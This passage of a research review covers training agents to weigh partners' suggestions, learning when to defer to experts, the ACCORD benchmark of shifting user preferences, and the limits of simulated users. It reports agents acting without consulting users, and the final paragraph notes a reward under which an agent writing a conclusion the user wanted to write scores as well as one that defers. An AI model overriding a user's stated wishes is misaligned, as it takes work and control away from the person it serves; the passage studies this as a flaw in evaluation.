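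Nath and Krishnaswamy argue that agents trained by DPO or standard reinforcement learning are generally suboptimal when another party makes suggestions to change what they do. They assume that training has produced the best policy for an ordinary decision process, in which a suggestion is just another part of the text. The best policy can be different when the process includes the other party's attempts to influence the agent. Their theorem excludes cases where the suggestions have little influence or the reward fully captures their effects.

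If the partner follows a fixed policy and the agent trains on the final results of whole conversations with that partner, the reward already includes the effects of bad suggestions. The argument therefore applies best to training on judgements made without observing a suggestion's consequences. The theorem also doesn't show how much performance such an agent loses in practice.

Their method trains with PPO and adds a penalty. It compares the agent's usual probabilities for its reply with the probabilities when its instructions state that the partner's suggestion will definitely not help:

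objective = task return − λ₁ × (gap from a reference policy) − λ₂ × (gap from the agent told that the suggestion won't help)

A larger λ₂ makes the agent rely more on its own reasoning, and an extremely large one would make it ignore good suggestions as well as bad ones. In the card task, λ₂ = 0.2 worked best, while 0.01 and 1 did worse.

With GPT-4o as the partner, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.88 for accuracy on the card task, compared with 0.82 for DPO and 0.81 for ordinary PPO. On a task about deducing the weights of blocks, it scored 14.1 and DPO scored 9.6. In a smaller test, hiding the partner's suggestions lowered the trained agent's card score to 0.75, which is good evidence that the agent used them.

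No people took part in the main experiments, and Nath and Krishnaswamy leave human suggestions to future work. Using the method with a person would also require separating her claims from her preferences. For example, "Let me write the conclusion" expresses a preference, but it may look as unhelpful to the task as "Turn over the 8", which is a logical mistake.

### Learning when to hand over

Sometimes the agent lacks knowledge instead of instructions. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, train a group of language-model agents to decide when to hand a problem to an expert. Each agent can endorse another agent's answer, write a new one or defer. The reward is

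correctness − cost of the action

where endorsing is free, writing a new answer may cost a little and deferring costs most. If the agents are right with probability p, the expert with probability q and deferring costs c more than answering, deferring pays when q − c is greater than p.

Training compares the rewards of the three actions in the same situation and makes the better ones more likely. It also teaches the agents to reproduce the expert's solutions, so that they need less help later. The table shows accuracy on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition maths (AMC) and general knowledge (MMLU), with the share of decisions to defer in brackets.

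| Training | GSM8K | AMC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% (29%) | 33.3% (24%) | 68.3% (19%) |
| When to defer | 88.4% (26%) | 32.5% (20%) | 70.5% (15%) |
| When to defer, plus expert solutions | 89.9% (17%) | 35.8% (12%) | 73.6% (5%) |

Learning when to defer reduced the requests for help but barely changed accuracy on the two maths tests, while studying the expert's solutions improved accuracy more. The full system also beat the best groups of agents without an expert, which scored 84.9%, 20.5% and 69.9%. But the untrained version also beat them on both maths tests, so much of the full system's advantage over these groups comes from having an expert to ask.

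The "human expert" in these experiments was GPT-4o-mini. In an additional study, 20 PhD students answered selected questions in advance, and the system retrieved their answers when an agent deferred. The students alone got 97.5% on the competition problems, while the agents with access to their answers got 61.7%. With GPT-4o as the expert instead, the agents got 33.3%. Human help was clearly valuable, but the agents missed many chances to use it. Because the students had answered in advance, the study couldn't measure how much an interruption burdens a person.

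This kind of deferral is also only suitable for questions with a correct answer. An expert can solve a maths problem for any user, but only the user knows whether she prefers a cheap flight or a short one.

### Preferences that change along the way

Users may not know all their preferences when a task begins. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents with simulated users whose preferences emerge or give way during the task. It has 100 shopping scenarios, with about 5 preferences each, and 100 travel scenarios, with about 11 each. The benchmark distinguishes four types of preference. The table shows how well five models satisfied each type by the end of the task, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest, on a scale from 0 to 1.

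| Preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | She forgot to give her dates | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Flexible | She would accept a layover | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Unachievable | No flight fits her budget, so she has to compromise | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Triggered | She wants checked luggage once she sees a fare that includes it | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

Flexible preferences score highest partly because the agent gets some credit even when it misses them. To bring out a triggered preference, the agent has to show the user the relevant detail. Asking "Do you have any other preferences?" won't work, because she doesn't have the preference yet. The paper describes triggered preferences as the hardest type in both settings, but in the travel setting, some models did worse on unachievable ones.

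The five models were Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even the best one satisfied every preference in only 29% of shopping and 21% of travel scenarios. This measure is demanding, since an agent with an independent 90% chance of satisfying each of 11 preferences would satisfy all of them only 31% of the time. Average scores were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, so the agents usually got much of the result right.

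They also talked to the user very little. In at least half of the shopping tasks that DeepSeek completed with the standard prompt, it sent the user no messages. A second prompt made the models decide before every step whether they were unsure about a preference and, if so, ask the user. It didn't consistently help the stronger models. With this prompt, Llama asked so many questions in the travel task that its completion rate fell from 96% to 23%. *ACCORD* concludes that agents need training for this, although it didn't test any of the training methods above.

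The exact figures are uncertain. The paper's text describes one run per scenario, while its results table reports three. If each scenario was run once, a rate of 29% has a margin of error of about 9 points. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't show how newer models would perform. The paper also notes that its two settings may not represent other work, such as software engineering, and that it didn't measure trust or frustration.

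### What simulated users leave out

Some of the failures in *ACCORD* came from the simulated user, which was played by GPT-5.1. The researchers checked whether it followed its instructions. When an agent mentioned the detail that should trigger a preference, the simulated user revealed the preference correctly in 78% of shopping tests and 75% of travel tests, so an agent could do everything right and still not learn what the user wanted. In travel, 17% of the simulated user's messages failed at least one check.

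A simulated user can also follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. ColBench's users answer from a reference solution and are always willing to take another question. Real users forget what they said, lose patience and sometimes abandon the task. CollabLLM's token penalty accounts for some of the burden of a long conversation, but it is capped at 1, so beyond that point longer conversations incur no further penalty. *ACCORD* warns that gains with its simulated users may not carry over to people, and cites *Lost in Simulation* (2026) by Seshadri and colleagues, whose subtitle calls such users "unreliable proxies".

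Recordings of real conversations can make a simulation more realistic. Developers could compare how often people and simulated users answer a question, change their minds or give up, and then train with several simulated users that cover the range of behavior seen in people. As with simulated cooks, they should keep at least one out of training to test whether the agent has only learned to please the others.

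More realistic behaviour won't help if the reward leaves out what the user cares about. For example, CollabLLM's writing task scores the finished article by how closely it resembles a reference article. If a user wants to write the conclusion herself, an agent that writes it for her can get the same task score as one that lets her write it.
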